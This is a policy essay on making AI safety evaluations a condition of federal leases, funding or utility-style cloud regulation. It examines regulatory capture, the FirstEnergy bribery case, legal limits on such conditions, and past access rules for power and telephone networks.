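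Since June 2025, the NIH has required institutions to post the minutes of their biosafety committee meetings online. Outsiders can now check these committees without requesting the records from each institution.

### The gap for private research

The guidelines do not bind a company that receives no NIH support for recombinant DNA research. The NIH encourages such companies to follow them, and many have. A company may do so to reassure its insurers, investors and neighbours, or to avoid a lawsuit after an accident. If it stops, the NIH has no grant to withdraw.

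Congress considered several bills in 1977 and 1978 to extend the rules to private laboratories but passed none. Cambridge, Massachusetts, passed its own ordinance in 1977, which made the guidelines binding on all recombinant DNA research in the city, including research by companies. Cambridge later became a major centre of biotechnology, which is some evidence that binding safety rules need not drive an industry away. But companies also had a strong reason to accept the rules, because they wanted to be near Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

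In May 2025 President Trump issued Executive Order 14292, which ordered tougher funding terms for dangerous research on microbes. An institution that violates them could lose its current federal funding and become ineligible for life-sciences grants for up to five years. Trump also told officials to propose ways to govern research that receives no federal funding, including new legislation if they found gaps in their powers.

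The private gap would be much larger in AI, because private investors and customers pay for most frontier AI development, whereas the NIH funds a large part of universities' biomedical research. Federal contracts give the government some leverage. In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. At a cost of $10 million a day, the full value of such a contract would cover only a 20-day delay to a new model.

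### What a government may demand

American law gives the government considerable freedom to set conditions on the use of its property and money. The main constitutional limit is the doctrine of unconstitutional conditions, which bars the government from making people give up a constitutional right in return for a benefit, even one it could withhold entirely.

The Supreme Court applied this doctrine in *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013). Congress had funded groups fighting HIV/AIDS abroad on the condition that they adopt a policy explicitly opposing prostitution. Some groups feared that this would alienate the sex workers they were trying to help. The court ruled in their favour by six votes to two, holding that the government could decide which activities its money paid for but could not use that money to control what the groups said outside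 the programme.

A requirement to evaluate a model for help with cyber-attacks would probably pass this test, because it concerns a company's conduct rather than its beliefs. A requirement to endorse the government's views on AI risk would probably fail. Rules on the answers a model may give would be harder to judge, because a developer could argue that they restrict speech, especially if they also applied to models with no connection to the federal site.

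An earlier case supports conditions that cover a whole organisation. In *Rumsfeld v. Forum for Academic and Institutional Rights* (2006), the Supreme Court upheld a law under which a university could lose federal funding if any part of it denied military recruiters equal access to students. The court reasoned that Congress could make this access a condition of funding because it could have required the access directly. If Congress may require all frontier developers to test their models, it could probably also make testing a condition of leasing federal land.

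Developers might also object that an evaluation exposes trade secrets. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court considered a law that required pesticide makers to submit safety data before they could sell their products. It held that companies could not claim compensation if they had submitted the data knowing how the government might use or disclose them. A government that wants access to model weights should therefore state in the lease who may examine them and what the examiners may disclose.

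The agency must also have the legal power to impose the condition. Perkins Coie notes that the Energy Department leases its land under the Atomic Energy Act and other property laws. A president cannot expand the powers those laws grant by executive order. Tenants could argue that Congress let the department manage land but not regulate AI models. The department would have a better case for testing models that run on its own site than for testing all of a tenant's models. A utility regulator can likewise act only within the mandate its legislature gives it.

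### How long the conditions last

Executive Order 14141 lasted 190 days. A president can revoke a predecessor's order without asking Congress or the companies affected, so a developer that dislikes a new condition may wait until after the next election to apply for a lease.

A signed lease is harder to undo than an executive order. If a company had accepted an evaluation clause in early 2025, the clause would have remained in its lease after Trump revoked the order. But the department could have agreed to remove the clause, or stopped enforcing it.

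Signed contracts also protect companies from new safety conditions. In *Mobil Oil v. United States* (2000), two oil companies had paid $156 million for offshore leases before Congress passed a law that delayed their plans. The Supreme Court ruled that the government had broken the contracts and must return the money. Under the Energy Department's timetable for Idaho, a lease signed at the end of 2026 would run until at least the middle of 2038. If the lease had no evaluation clause, a later administration might have to pay the company to accept one.

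Congress could still pass a testing law that applied to every developer, including federal tenants, and the government would usually not owe the tenants compensation for such a general law. Repealing it would take another act of Congress. The law would still need willing officials and money to work, and a law can pass without funding, as California's CalCompute law did.

The recombinant DNA guidelines have lasted for 50 years without a statute of their own. The NIH has relaxed them several times as experience showed that many experiments were safer than scientists had feared. Universities need new grants every few years, so the NIH can change its conditions without breaking a long contract. A company that leases public land for a data centre, by contrast, may need nothing more from the government for a decade. Shorter leases would let the government update its safety conditions more often,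 but they would make a site less attractive to a company that had to spend billions of dollars building on it.

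## How often utility regulators have been captured

A company can turn down a public computer or a federal lease. It cannot opt out of rules that cover its whole industry, but it can try to influence the regulator that sets them. Nobody has a reliable count of how often utility regulators have been captured, meaning that they came to serve the companies they regulate instead of the public. Researchers have found plenty of evidence that companies influence regulators' decisions, but much less evidence that they control whole agencies.

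### Why regulators may favour companies

Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and run mainly for its benefit. The article became the founding text of capture theory, although it never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", as Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*.

Stigler argues that an industry might want subsidies, fixed prices or restrictions on substitute products from the state, but that it often gains most from limits on new competitors, because new companies would claim a share of any subsidy. When Stigler wrote, for example, the US Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed a single new major airline to start since the board's creation in 1938.

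Who fights over such a policy depends partly on how widely its costs and gains are spread. Stigler put the cost of American quotas on imported oil at $5 billion a year or more. Spread over about 200 million people, that was roughly $25 each, too little for most of them to study oil policy or organise against it. A small number of oil companies shared a gain equivalent to about $2.5 billion in cash, so each had a good reason to lobby.

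Stigler tested the theory on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were starting to compete with railways. The limits were looser where farmers owned more trucks, where railways mostly carried goods over long distances and so faced less competition from trucks, and where roads were better. Together these factors explained about half the variation between states in the limits for four-wheel trucks. This suggests that farmers, railways and the public's interest in protecting weak roads all influenced the limits, and that no single industry had complete control.

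Sam Peltzman explained why in a 1976 paper, *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation*. In this model, a regulator or politician wants support from both consumers and companies. A higher price increases the company's profit and its support, but loses support among consumers. The regulator keeps raising the price until

support gained per extra dollar of profit × extra profit per dollar of price = support lost per dollar of price

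Peltzman's theory predicts that companies will usually get part of what they want. At the price that maximizes a company's profit, a small cut costs the company almost nothing but still pleases consumers, so a regulator who needs any consumer support will choose a lower price.

Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole added the problem of secret information in 1991. Suppose a utility claims that its service costs $100 million a year when the true cost is $80 million. If the regulator's staff report this, the company loses $20 million a year. It would pay up to that amount for their silence, perhaps by offering them well-paid jobs later. The legislature cannot easily punish the staff because it doesn't know what they found. But it can reward them for reporting that a company has overstated its costs, or set prices so that the company gains less from hiding them.

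An AI developer's secret might be a failed safety test. If a new model earned $10 million a day, hiding the failure for a month would be worth $300 million.

### How a return on capital rewards overbuilding

Regulation can also produce poor results even when the regulator is honest. American electricity utilities can generally pass operating costs such as fuel and wages on to customers without a mark-up, but they earn a return on the capital they invest. American Affairs' *How Will Data Centers Pay for Power?* calls this a "spend more, make more" system. Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson showed in 1962 that if the permitted return is higher than the return investors require, a company gains by using more capital than it needs.

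Suppose a utility can meet rising demand either by building a $100 million substation or by paying large customers $8 million a year to use less electricity at busy times. Its investors require a return of 7 per cent, and the regulator allows 10 per cent. If the substation lasts 30 years, it costs customers about $13.3 million in the first year: a $10 million return and $3.3 million for depreciation. Shareholders receive $3 million more than they required. The payments to large customers would save customers as a whole $5.3 million that year but earn shareholders nothing, so the utility has a reason to propose the substation.

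Economists who tested the theory in the 1970s got mixed results, partly because regulators can refuse to pay for unnecessary projects. Still, a cloud company under this kind of regulation would profit from buying more chips but not from hiring more people to check its customers. The regulator could allow a return on safety spending too, but the company would then profit from expensive safety measures whether or not they worked.

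### What the statistical studies found

George Stigler and Claire Friedland published the first well-known test, *What Can Regulators Regulate?*, in 1962. They compared electricity prices in American states with and without a regulatory commission at intervals between 1912 and 1937. After accounting for city size, fuel costs, hydroelectric power and income, they found no clear effect of regulation on average prices.

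That suggests the commissions were ineffective, but it is not evidence of capture, since a commission working for the companies would likely have raised prices. City governments also controlled prices in many states that had no commission, so the study did not compare regulation with a free market.

Gregg Jarrell's *The Demand for State Regulation of the Electric Utility Industry* (1978) provides stronger evidence of capture. Jarrell found that, before regulation, electricity prices and profits were lower in the states that set up commissions first than in those that followed. If states had created commissions to stop monopolies from overcharging, the early adopters should have had the highest prices. After the early adopters set up their commissions, their prices and profits rose relative to those in the other states.

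One explanation is that companies wanted state regulation to protect them from competition and from demanding city governments. Another is that cities had kept prices too low for companies to finance new power stations, in which case higher prices might have helped people waiting for a connection. Jarrell's comparison cannot fully separate the two explanations.

Later work examined how the method of selecting regulators affects their decisions. Besley and Coate (2003) argue in *Elected versus Appointed Regulators* that few people choose a governor because of utility policy, so a governor can appoint commissioners whom utility companies like, but that utility policy is the main issue when voters elect commissioners directly. According to an overview by Besley, an earlier version of the study compared average electricity prices in 40 states that had kept the same selection method since the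 1960s. The states that elected their commissioners had policies more favourable to consumers, including lower household prices. Besley also cites a study of 1985 data that found lower telephone prices in states with elected commissioners.

States that elect their commissioners may differ in other ways that affect prices, and low prices can discourage useful investment. Even so, the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that industry always wins. They suggest that regulators respond to voters when voters pay attention.

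In *Regulatory Capture*, Dal Bó (2006) reviewed research on prices, how regulators are selected, and officials who move between government and industry, and found little evidence on the causes or consequences of capture. Moss and Carpenter thought this was still broadly true several years later, in *Conclusion*, the final chapter of a book on preventing capture. They suspected that most agencies suffer from some improper influence, but that few do so much harm that the public would be better off without them.

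Some scholars call capture "weak" if the regulation still does more good than harm and "strong" if it does not. Suppose a safety rule prevents $500 million of expected harm a year and costs $100 million a year to follow. If lobbying reduces the harm prevented to $200 million, the public still gains $100 million, so capture is weak. If lobbying reduces it to $50 million, the public loses $50 million, so capture is strong and the government should repair or repeal the rule.

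Some famous examples of capture look less convincing when re-examined. In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission refused to open more frequencies to broadcasters, and scholars later described this as a favour to existing stations. Moss and Carpenter report that a re-examination found no evidence of improper influence. Listeners and radio manufacturers had also supported the decision.

None of this shows that capture is rare, because successful secret influence leaves little for researchers to find. The electricity studies also mostly measure prices, and a regulator that keeps prices low could still be careless about safety.

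### FirstEnergy and House Bill 6

FirstEnergy, an electricity company based in Akron, Ohio, reported hundreds of millions of dollars in losses in 2016, mainly from its nuclear subsidiary. It wanted the state to rescue the subsidiary's power stations. It admitted what it did next in a 2021 agreement with federal prosecutors (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of Ohio, *FirstEnergy deferred prosecution agreement*).

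Between 2017 and March 2020, FirstEnergy and its subsidiary paid about $60 million to Generation Now, a non-profit that the state politician Larry Householder controlled. About $15 million of this passed through another non-profit, which FirstEnergy executives had set up in Delaware because the law there made it harder to find out who was behind it. The money helped elect Householder's chosen candidates in 2018 and make him speaker of the Ohio House of Representatives in January 2019, according to ABC News' *Utility will pay $20 million to avoid prosecution in Ohio bribery scheme*.

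House Bill 6 became law that July. It entitled two nuclear power stations to an estimated $150 million a year from 2021 to 2027, Power Magazine reports, or about $1 billion in total. It also guaranteed FirstEnergy's local utilities revenue based on 2018, a year of high electricity sales. When opponents tried to repeal the law by referendum, Householder's group spent $38 million on a campaign to stop them.

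FirstEnergy also paid Sam Randazzo, who later became its main regulator. Randazzo was a lawyer for large industrial electricity users, whose interests often conflicted with FirstEnergy's, but FirstEnergy paid his own companies more than $22 million under consulting contracts between 2010 and January 2019. It paid the last $4.3 million shortly before Governor Mike DeWine appointed him to chair the Public Utilities Commission of Ohio, which sets the prices that FirstEnergy's local utilities charge.

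FirstEnergy admitted that it made the $4.3 million payment in return for official help. Randazzo helped draft and promote House Bill 6. In November 2019 the commission also cancelled a review of FirstEnergy's prices, due in 2024, that the company had expected to reduce its income.

The commission's normal price reviews did not uncover the scheme. Martin and Peskoe (2025), in *Extracting Profits from the Public*, note that FirstEnergy had recorded some of its lobbying costs as legitimate business expenses and included them in customers' bills. A federal audit found this only after a criminal investigation had revealed what to look for.

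Householder is serving a 20-year prison sentence. Randazzo resigned in November 2020 and died by suicide in 2024 while facing state and federal charges. According to ABC News' *Ex-FirstEnergy executives reindicted in Ohio in $60 million corruption scheme* (2026), the state trial of FirstEnergy's former chief executive, Chuck Jones, and its former top lobbyist, Michael Dowling, ended in a mistrial in March 2026. The jury could not agree on a verdict after six weeks of evidence. One dispute was whether Randazzo counted as a public official when the payment arrived.

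Ohio's attorney general said 10 of the 12 jurors had favoured conviction, News From The States reports. A grand jury indicted both men again in June. They deny wrongdoing, and in July a new attorney general expected the retrial to begin in the autumn, according to the Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *FirstEnergy Corruption Case Heads Back to Trial* (2026).

FirstEnergy agreed to pay $230 million in 2021 to avoid a federal prosecution. It later paid $20 million to settle with the state and a $100 million penalty to the federal securities regulator. In November 2025 Randazzo's former commission, the Public Utilities Commission of Ohio, ordered the company's utilities to pay $250.7 million (*PUCO orders FirstEnergy utilities pay $250 million penalty, issue customer refunds*, 2025). The order included three times the amount spent on House Bill 6. A settlement in January 2026 replaced that order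 with $249 million for customers and $20 million for low-income households, according to News 5 Cleveland's *PUCO approves settlement returning $249 million to FirstEnergy customers*.

These penalties and refunds total about $620 million, less than the $1 billion that House Bill 6 promised the nuclear plants. If it could have kept the subsidy, a company that cared only about money might have gone ahead even knowing it would be caught. But Ohio repealed the nuclear subsidies in 2021, before customers had started to pay them, and executives also risked prison.

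The commission has since become a tougher regulator. In November 2026, its staff recommended steep cuts to FirstEnergy's latest request for higher prices (Lutz, 2026, *FirstEnergy Ohio defends rate hikes ahead of public hearings*). The staff objected to more than $20 million in unexplained expenses and $394,000 for coffee service.

### Lobbying over data centres

Most companies can influence regulators without breaking the law. Martin and Peskoe reviewed nearly 50 state proceedings on electricity prices for data centres. Utilities want data centres as customers because they earn a return on the power lines and other equipment they build to serve them. Utilities also prepare the accounts that regulators rely on, and often ask regulators to keep their contracts with data centres secret.

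Regulators may find it hard to refuse a contract because politicians may already have praised the investment, and technology companies have repeatedly warned that high prices could make them build elsewhere. Martin and Peskoe doubt utilities' assurances that households are not paying part of the data centres' costs. Secrecy makes them suspicious, but it also makes it hard to measure how much households pay.

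In August 2026, companies including Amazon and Anthropic lobbied over seven California bills to regulate data centres, according to *The data center backlash is here* (Ortiz and Johnson, 2026). The biggest spender was Pacific Gas & Electric, a utility that had earlier recorded its second-largest quarter of lobbying since 1999. The year before, four bills had failed or were weakened after industry lobbying. California does not require companies to report how much they spend on each bill, so nobody can match the spending to the results.

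The public has been more active than Stigler's theory would predict. A Gallup poll in May 2026 found that seven in ten Americans opposed data centres in their communities, and hundreds of cities considered or passed bans that year. People can organise when they see a cost on their electricity bill or a building site near their home.

### How companies could capture a compute regulator

The risks from an AI model are harder to see than a building site. A safety regulator would protect many people from accidents that might never happen, while its rules would impose immediate costs on a few large companies. Public pressure might come only after a disaster. Moss and Carpenter cite research showing that American mine-safety regulators enforced rules more aggressively after well-publicised accidents.

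The regulator would also struggle to find independent experts, because many of the people who understand frontier models best work for the companies that build them. Moss and Carpenter note that in complex industries, even honest regulators may decide in companies' favour because they depend on those companies for information. Regulators may also come to share the industry's view of what the public needs.

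Outside evaluators such as METR also depend on developers, and an evaluator that criticises a company may worry about losing access to the company's next model. A legal right of access would remove much of that worry if it covered the model itself and not just documents about it.

Governments often want investment from the companies they oversee, and the Energy Department would have been in this position under President Biden's leases. The Minerals Management Service, which regulated American offshore drilling, had a similar conflict because it also collected revenue from the oil industry. Moss and Carpenter report that voters and legislators, as well as oil companies, put pressure on the agency. The government broke it up after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010.

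AI companies might not always push for weaker rules. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) reports Peltzman's point that drug testing and the banking reforms of 2010 were easier for large companies to afford than for small ones. Similarly, a £250,000 evaluation would take a quarter of a start-up's £1 million budget but a tiny share of a frontier developer's. Large developers might therefore support a costly test that they expected to pass.

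A high compute threshold would exempt most small companies and reduce this danger. Politics can also favour small firms. In Stigler's oil figures, the smallest refineries received import quotas equal to 11.4 per cent of their daily oil use, compared with 3.8 per cent for the largest. Moss and Carpenter think that companies now try to weaken regulation more often than they try to use it against competitors.

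If a developer weakened a test, the result could be worse than having no test, because customers and officials might trust the regulator's certificate and stop doing their own checks.

### Separate regulators and the president's power

Governments can separate safety regulation from the promotion of an industry. Congress did this for nuclear power in 1974, when it split the Atomic Energy Commission into two agencies. In 1996 it removed promoting aviation from the Federal Aviation Administration's duties. But the agency still relied on Boeing's employees for much of the 737 MAX's safety certification, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. A separate AI regulator would likewise need its own experts.

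Laffont and another economist, David Martimort, argued in 1999 that several regulators are harder to corrupt than one, because a company has to hide the same information from all of them. But AI expertise is so scarce that splitting it among agencies could leave each one more dependent on the industry. A single well-staffed regulator, with an outside auditor to check its work, might be better.

A new federal regulator would also find it hard to stay independent of the president. Congress had long protected the heads of many federal commissions by letting presidents dismiss them only for reasons such as neglect of duty. On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that this protection was unconstitutional for the Federal Trade Commission, overruling *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had upheld it.

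The majority held that the president must be able to remove officials who exercise executive power. That power includes making binding rules for private companies, deciding cases against them and suing them in federal court, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). A federal compute regulator would probably do all three, so Congress probably could not protect its leaders from dismissal. The ruling also casts doubt on similar protections at the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversees electricity sales between states, although the court did not rule on them.

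The court treated the Federal Reserve differently in *Trump v. Cook*, issued the same day. The Congressional Research Service says the court upheld protections for the central bank's governors because of the bank's distinct history. According to Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, the court ruled more narrowly that the administration had not given Lisa Cook a chance to argue her case. A new AI agency could not claim a history like the Federal Reserve's.

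Presidential control does not have to lead to capture, since a president can also dismiss a commissioner who is too close to industry. But it would let companies concentrate their lobbying on the White House. Congress could require votes from commissioners of both parties before the agency changed a safety rule, though this could slow the agency down. The decision concerns the president's powers, so it does not stop states from protecting their own utility commissioners.

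### Money, publicity and changing sides

Secure funding can protect a regulator from annual budget threats, but it has not reliably prevented capture or political control. Ohio's commission was already funded by a levy on the companies it regulated when Randazzo became its chairman. Congress funded the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau through the Federal Reserve to keep it out of annual budget disputes, but in 2025 the bureau's acting director declined to request more money, and Congress nearly halved the maximum it could receive.

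Published decisions help outsiders find weak reasoning and challenge it in court, and they let journalists follow an agency's work. But in Ohio, the commission's decision to cancel the price review was public, and that did not expose the secret payments behind it. An AI regulator would need to publish its officials' meetings and financial interests, as well as test results and its reasons for approving a model. It could withhold details that would help someone misuse the model.

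Ohio also has an official advocate for household customers, the Ohio Consumers' Counsel. According to its *OCC's Five-Year Fight Pays Off*, the office opposed House Bill 6 before it passed and then pressed the commission to act for five years. The office could not stop the bill, but its legal staff kept the case going long after most customers would have given up. A similar advocate for AI safety could challenge weak decisions if it had access to confidential test results and a right to appeal.

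The evidence for completely banning officials from moving to the companies they regulate is weak, though many critics of capture want to stop such moves. *Between Boardrooms and the Beltway* (Duchin and Wang, 2024) traced the careers of senior federal regulators and found that those who had moved between government and business enforced the rules more strictly. These regulators may have known better where to look for violations, or wanted to impress future employers with their expertise. The comparison does not show how the same people would have behaved under a ban.

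Randazzo received FirstEnergy's money before he became a regulator, so a ban on jobs after leaving office would not have stopped him. A rule against appointing anyone whom a regulated company had recently paid would have excluded him. In AI, the same rule would exclude many of the people who know how to test a frontier model, unless the government trained its own experts and paid them enough to stay.

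## Whether a utility may refuse unsafe customers

Utility law exists to guarantee service on equal terms, but a safety condition works by withholding service, so even an honest and independent compute regulator would face a conflict between them. Publishing the condition and applying it to every customer in the same position could reconcile the two, but an ordinary utility regulator would need new legislation to impose one.

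### Equal service on published terms

The duty to serve predates electric utilities. English judges held centuries ago that innkeepers and carriers who offered their services to the public could not turn a traveller away without good reason. In *Munn v. Illinois* (1877), the US Supreme Court let Illinois cap what Chicago's grain warehouses could charge, because they controlled the route to market for much of the region's grain. Legislatures later put similar duties on suppliers of gas, electricity and telephone service.

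A utility must also treat its customers equally. The Federal Power Act, which governs electricity sales between states, bans any "undue" preference. A utility may still vary its prices or terms to reflect real differences between customers. A steel mill may pay less per kilowatt-hour than a house because it takes power at high voltage, which costs less to supply. But a utility may not offer one mill a better price than an identical mill next door.

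The tariff makes these duties enforceable because a company generally may not depart from its filed terms, even by private agreement. In *AT&T v. Central Office Telephone* (1998), a reseller of AT&T's long-distance service claimed that AT&T had broken promises of faster set-up and better billing. The Supreme Court rejected the claims because the promises were not in the tariff. Under the same rule, a cloud provider could not privately excuse a favoured developer from a safety test in its tariff, and a regulator could not rely on a private agreement between a provider and a developer to impose a test.

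### When a utility may refuse service

A utility can usually disconnect a customer who does not pay, tampers with the meter or keeps its engineers from reaching the equipment. It can also refuse a connection that fails its technical standards, for example because a large motor would cause voltage dips in neighbouring buildings. These grounds concern payment and the network, so they do not normally let the utility ask what a customer uses the electricity for, or whether that use is legal.

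Unsafe wiring is the closest parallel to an unsafe model, because a fire can spread to people who never dealt with the utility. Many American utilities will not connect a new building until a local inspector has approved its wiring. The inspector does not work for the utility and applies a detailed electrical code, first published nationally in 1897. AI testers have no comparable code that specifies which results are acceptable.

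Legislatures have sometimes required utilities to refuse customers because of what those customers do or who they are. Under the Wire Act of 1961, an American telephone company must cut off a line after a law-enforcement agency notifies it in writing that someone is using the line for illegal gambling across state borders. The company must give the customer reasonable notice, and the customer can challenge the cutoff in court. The company is not liable for complying with the agency.

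A 2026 Florida law forbids electric utilities from knowingly supplying a very large customer that is a foreign entity tied to China, Russia or certain other countries. The ban resembles the know-your-customer check that the Commerce Department proposed for cloud companies, except that the utility must refuse service rather than just file a report. The word "knowingly" weakens the ban, because a utility that doesn't investigate who owns a customer may not learn of these ties.

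Customers have procedural rights as well. In *Memphis Light, Gas & Water v. Craft* (1978), the Supreme Court held that before disconnecting customers, a city-owned utility had to tell them how to dispute a bill. A government that ran a compute utility would probably owe a developer at least the same notice before cutting off service, though it could act faster in an emergency.

### A safety condition as a tariff term

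A cloud provider's tariff might require any customer that wants to offer the public a model it trained with more than 10²⁵ operations to first file a certificate from an accredited tester. The certificate would have to identify the exact weights and confirm that the model passed the required evaluations. The provider would have to start service within ten days of receiving it. A customer that the tester turns down could appeal to the regulator.

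This term applies to inference, and a separate one could cover copies of the model saved during training. Under both terms, the provider would rely partly on the customer's declarations, so the tariff could make a false declaration grounds for disconnection, like meter tampering.

An outside tester is essential because the large cloud companies also build models or invest in companies that do. If Google decided whether a rival's model was safe enough for Google's cloud, the rival would have reason to distrust the result. The ten-day limit matters for the same reason. Without it, a provider could delay a competitor by checking its paperwork slowly.

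A start-up might still call the term discriminatory because a £250,000 evaluation is a much heavier burden for it than for a frontier developer. The regulator could reply that the same threshold applies to everyone and reflects a difference in risk. But training compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do, so the regulator would need evidence that models above the threshold are more dangerous.

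The duty to serve could make the condition more attractive to developers. Under an ordinary contract, the provider may still choose another customer over a company that passes the test. Under a tariff, the certificate would entitle the company to service at the published price. If the rental price of a chip rose from £2 to £6 an hour during a shortage and the tariff price stayed at £2, a right to 1.4 million chip-hours would be worth £5.6 million. If the provider had no spare chips, however, the developer would have to wait in a queue.

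### What "public interest" lets a regulator do

Utility statutes often tell a commission to act in the "public interest". The Supreme Court read that phrase narrowly in *NAACP v. Federal Power Commission* (1976), so it may not cover preventing an AI disaster.

The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, had asked the commission to ban racial discrimination in employment by the gas and electricity companies it regulated. The commission replied that it had no such power, and the Supreme Court agreed. The Court held that "public interest" in a regulatory statute is "not a broad license to promote the general public welfare". Its meaning depends on the statute's purposes, which here were plentiful supplies of gas and electricity at reasonable prices.

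The court left the commission a smaller role. It could stop a company from passing the costs of discrimination, such as legal fees or back pay, on to customers. By the same reasoning, a commission with power over cloud prices could stop a provider from recovering the cost of a lawsuit over a dangerous customer. But the commission could not require the customer to test its models just because testing would benefit the public.

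A commission could try to connect model safety to its existing purposes. A model that helped someone attack the power grid would threaten the electricity supply, so an electricity regulator might claim an interest in it. That argument would justify a few cybersecurity tests at most, and none for biological weapons. Federal agencies face a further obstacle because the Supreme Court held in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) that they need clear authority from Congress for decisions of great economic and political importance.

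A statute would therefore have to make preventing serious harm from AI one of the regulator's purposes and give the regulator power to set tests and withhold service. It would also have to give testers a right to examine models, since a certificate is worth little if the developer controls what the tester sees. Providers would need protection from lawsuits for refusing customers when the rules required it, as telephone companies have under the Wire Act. Customers who were refused would need a quick way to appeal.

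### How access to power lines opened

Supporters of utility-regulated compute also want it to guarantee access. Governments have decades of experience forcing companies to share networks with their rivals. Otter Tail Power supplied electricity to 465 towns in Minnesota and the Dakotas. When some of them tried to set up their own electricity systems, the company refused to sell them wholesale power or to carry other suppliers' power over its lines. Elbow Lake, Minnesota, had to build its own power station.

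The Federal Power Commission could not order Otter Tail to carry other companies' power, because Congress had dropped that duty from the bill that became the 1935 law. The Justice Department sued under antitrust law instead, and in *Otter Tail Power Co. v. United States* (1973) the Supreme Court ruled by four votes to three that the company had illegally used its monopoly. The ruling helped those towns but set no general terms for using power lines.

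In 1992, Congress gave the commission's successor, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), wider powers to order access. FERC's Order 888, issued in 1996, required every utility under its authority that owned interstate power lines to publish a standard tariff and offer others the same terms it gave itself. FERC predicted savings of $3.8 billion to $5.4 billion a year.

Equal terms on paper did not remove all the owners' advantages. In 2007 FERC tightened the rules in Order 890, partly because utilities still had too much discretion in calculating the spare capacity on their lines. A utility that wanted to keep a rival out could say that the line was full. New power stations have also faced long waits to connect. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that a typical project finished in 2023 had taken nearly five years from connection request to operation, compared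 with less than two years for one finished in 2008. Much of that delay came from a surge in applications and the need for new lines, so it is not evidence of deliberate obstruction.

### The dispute over telephone lines

The Telecommunications Act of 1996 required America's local telephone companies to lease parts of their networks to competitors, a practice regulators call unbundling. A new company could rent the wire into a customer's home without buying the rest of the service. By 2004, competitors were renting complete lines and switching for about 17 million customers.

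The two sides fought over price for years. The Federal Communications Commission based rents on what an efficient company would spend to build the network with current technology. The incumbents wanted to recover what they had spent, which was more. The Supreme Court upheld the commission's method in 2002, but other court rulings weakened the sharing rules, and the commission began phasing out the cheapest form of access in 2005. Many companies that had built their business on rented lines then lost their main product.

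Incumbents could also process rivals' orders badly. Regulators found such failures at Verizon in New York, and Verizon paid $3 million to the federal government and $10 million to its competitors. A customer of one competitor then sued under antitrust law. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), the Supreme Court rejected the claim and took a narrow view of when a company must help its rivals. So if a cloud company turned away a developer today, the developer could not count on winning as the government did in *Otter Tail*.

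European governments relied on unbundling for longer. An EU regulation required it from the start of 2001, but prices were again a problem. In 2003 the European Commission fined Deutsche Telekom €12.6 million for charging rivals so much for access to its lines that they could not match its retail prices. In Britain, BT set up a separate division called Openreach in 2006 to serve BT and its rivals on equal terms. Rivals went from renting a few hundred thousand unbundled lines to more than five million in about three years, though lower prices and growing demand for broadband also helped.

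Economists disagree about whether unbundling was worthwhile. Robert Crandall, Allan Ingraham and Hal Singer found in 2004 that new American companies built fewer lines of their own in states where renting the incumbents' lines was cheap. Robert Willig and colleagues found in 2002 that lower rents were associated with more investment by the incumbents, perhaps because competition forced them to improve. AT&T, which was then renting lines from the incumbents, submitted that study to the regulator.

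European results were also mixed. Michał Grajek and Lars-Hendrik Röller studied more than 70 telephone companies in 20 countries and found in 2012 that stricter access rules reduced investment. Mattia Nardotto, Tommaso Valletti and Frank Verboven found in 2015 that unbundling in Britain increased the number of broadband users only in the early years but continued to improve service quality.

These studies measured different outcomes, so some of their results do not conflict. An entrant can build fewer lines while the incumbent builds more, and customers can get faster broadband from a smaller total investment. Comparisons are also difficult because regulators may set low rents where investment is already weak. The end of the dot-com boom in 2000 and 2001 also cut investment while the American rules were taking effect. The evidence suggests that forced access can bring in competitors quickly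 but may leave them dependent on the network owner and the regulator.

### Delay, prices and poor service in compute

Delay would do more damage in AI than in telephone service, because a copper wire is almost as useful a year later. Training compute is growing fivefold a year, so a developer that waits six months for chips needs about 2.2 times as many operations to keep the same position relative to the leaders. After a two-year wait, which is short for a dispute over telephone rents, it would need 25 times as many.

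Pricing would be difficult too. Suppose a chip and its share of the servers, network and building cost $40,000, and customers rent it for 80 per cent of the hours in a year. If the regulator spreads the cost over four years, each rented hour costs about $1.43 before electricity and profit. If it spreads the cost over six years, each hour costs about $0.95. Nobody knows in advance how long a chip will remain worth running, so providers would argue for four years and customers for six. If the regulator instead based the price on the cost of the latest equipment, as regulators have done for telephone lines, a better chip could lower the permitted price before the provider had recovered its costs.

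A provider could also supply every chip in the contract but connect them poorly. If a slower network cut a customer's utilisation from 34 per cent to 25 per cent, a 90-day run would take about 122 days. A tariff would therefore have to specify network speed and reliability as well as the number of chips.

Safety reviews would give providers another possible excuse for delay. A regulator could compare how long a provider took to connect its own AI division with how long it took to connect competitors, if the provider had to log both.

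### Proposals to regulate the cloud as a utility

The law professors Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman made one of the main scholarly cases for utility-style rules in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They see AI as layers, from chips and cloud computing up to models and applications, and argue that a few companies dominate the lower ones. Their remedies include separating the cloud business from the businesses that depend on it, requiring cloud companies to treat customers equally, and building public alternatives. These three mainly address market power, and none requires anyone to test a model.

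Nie and colleagues, who would give state utility commissions power over the cloud, propose no safety duties either. They object to several decisions by cloud companies about whom to serve and how. Google and Amazon, for example, stopped the messaging app Signal from using a technique that had helped people in Egypt, Oman, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates get around blocks on it. A safety regulator should take that example seriously, because a government that wanted to silence critics could abuse a power to refuse dangerous customers. A narrow list of tests for refusal and a right of appeal would reduce the risk.

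AI safety researchers have proposed duties for cloud providers, including record-keeping (Heim and colleagues) and identity checks (Egan and Heim), that do not depend on a duty to serve or on price regulation. A government could adopt these safety duties without the rest of utility law, which would avoid the disputes over rents and spare capacity.

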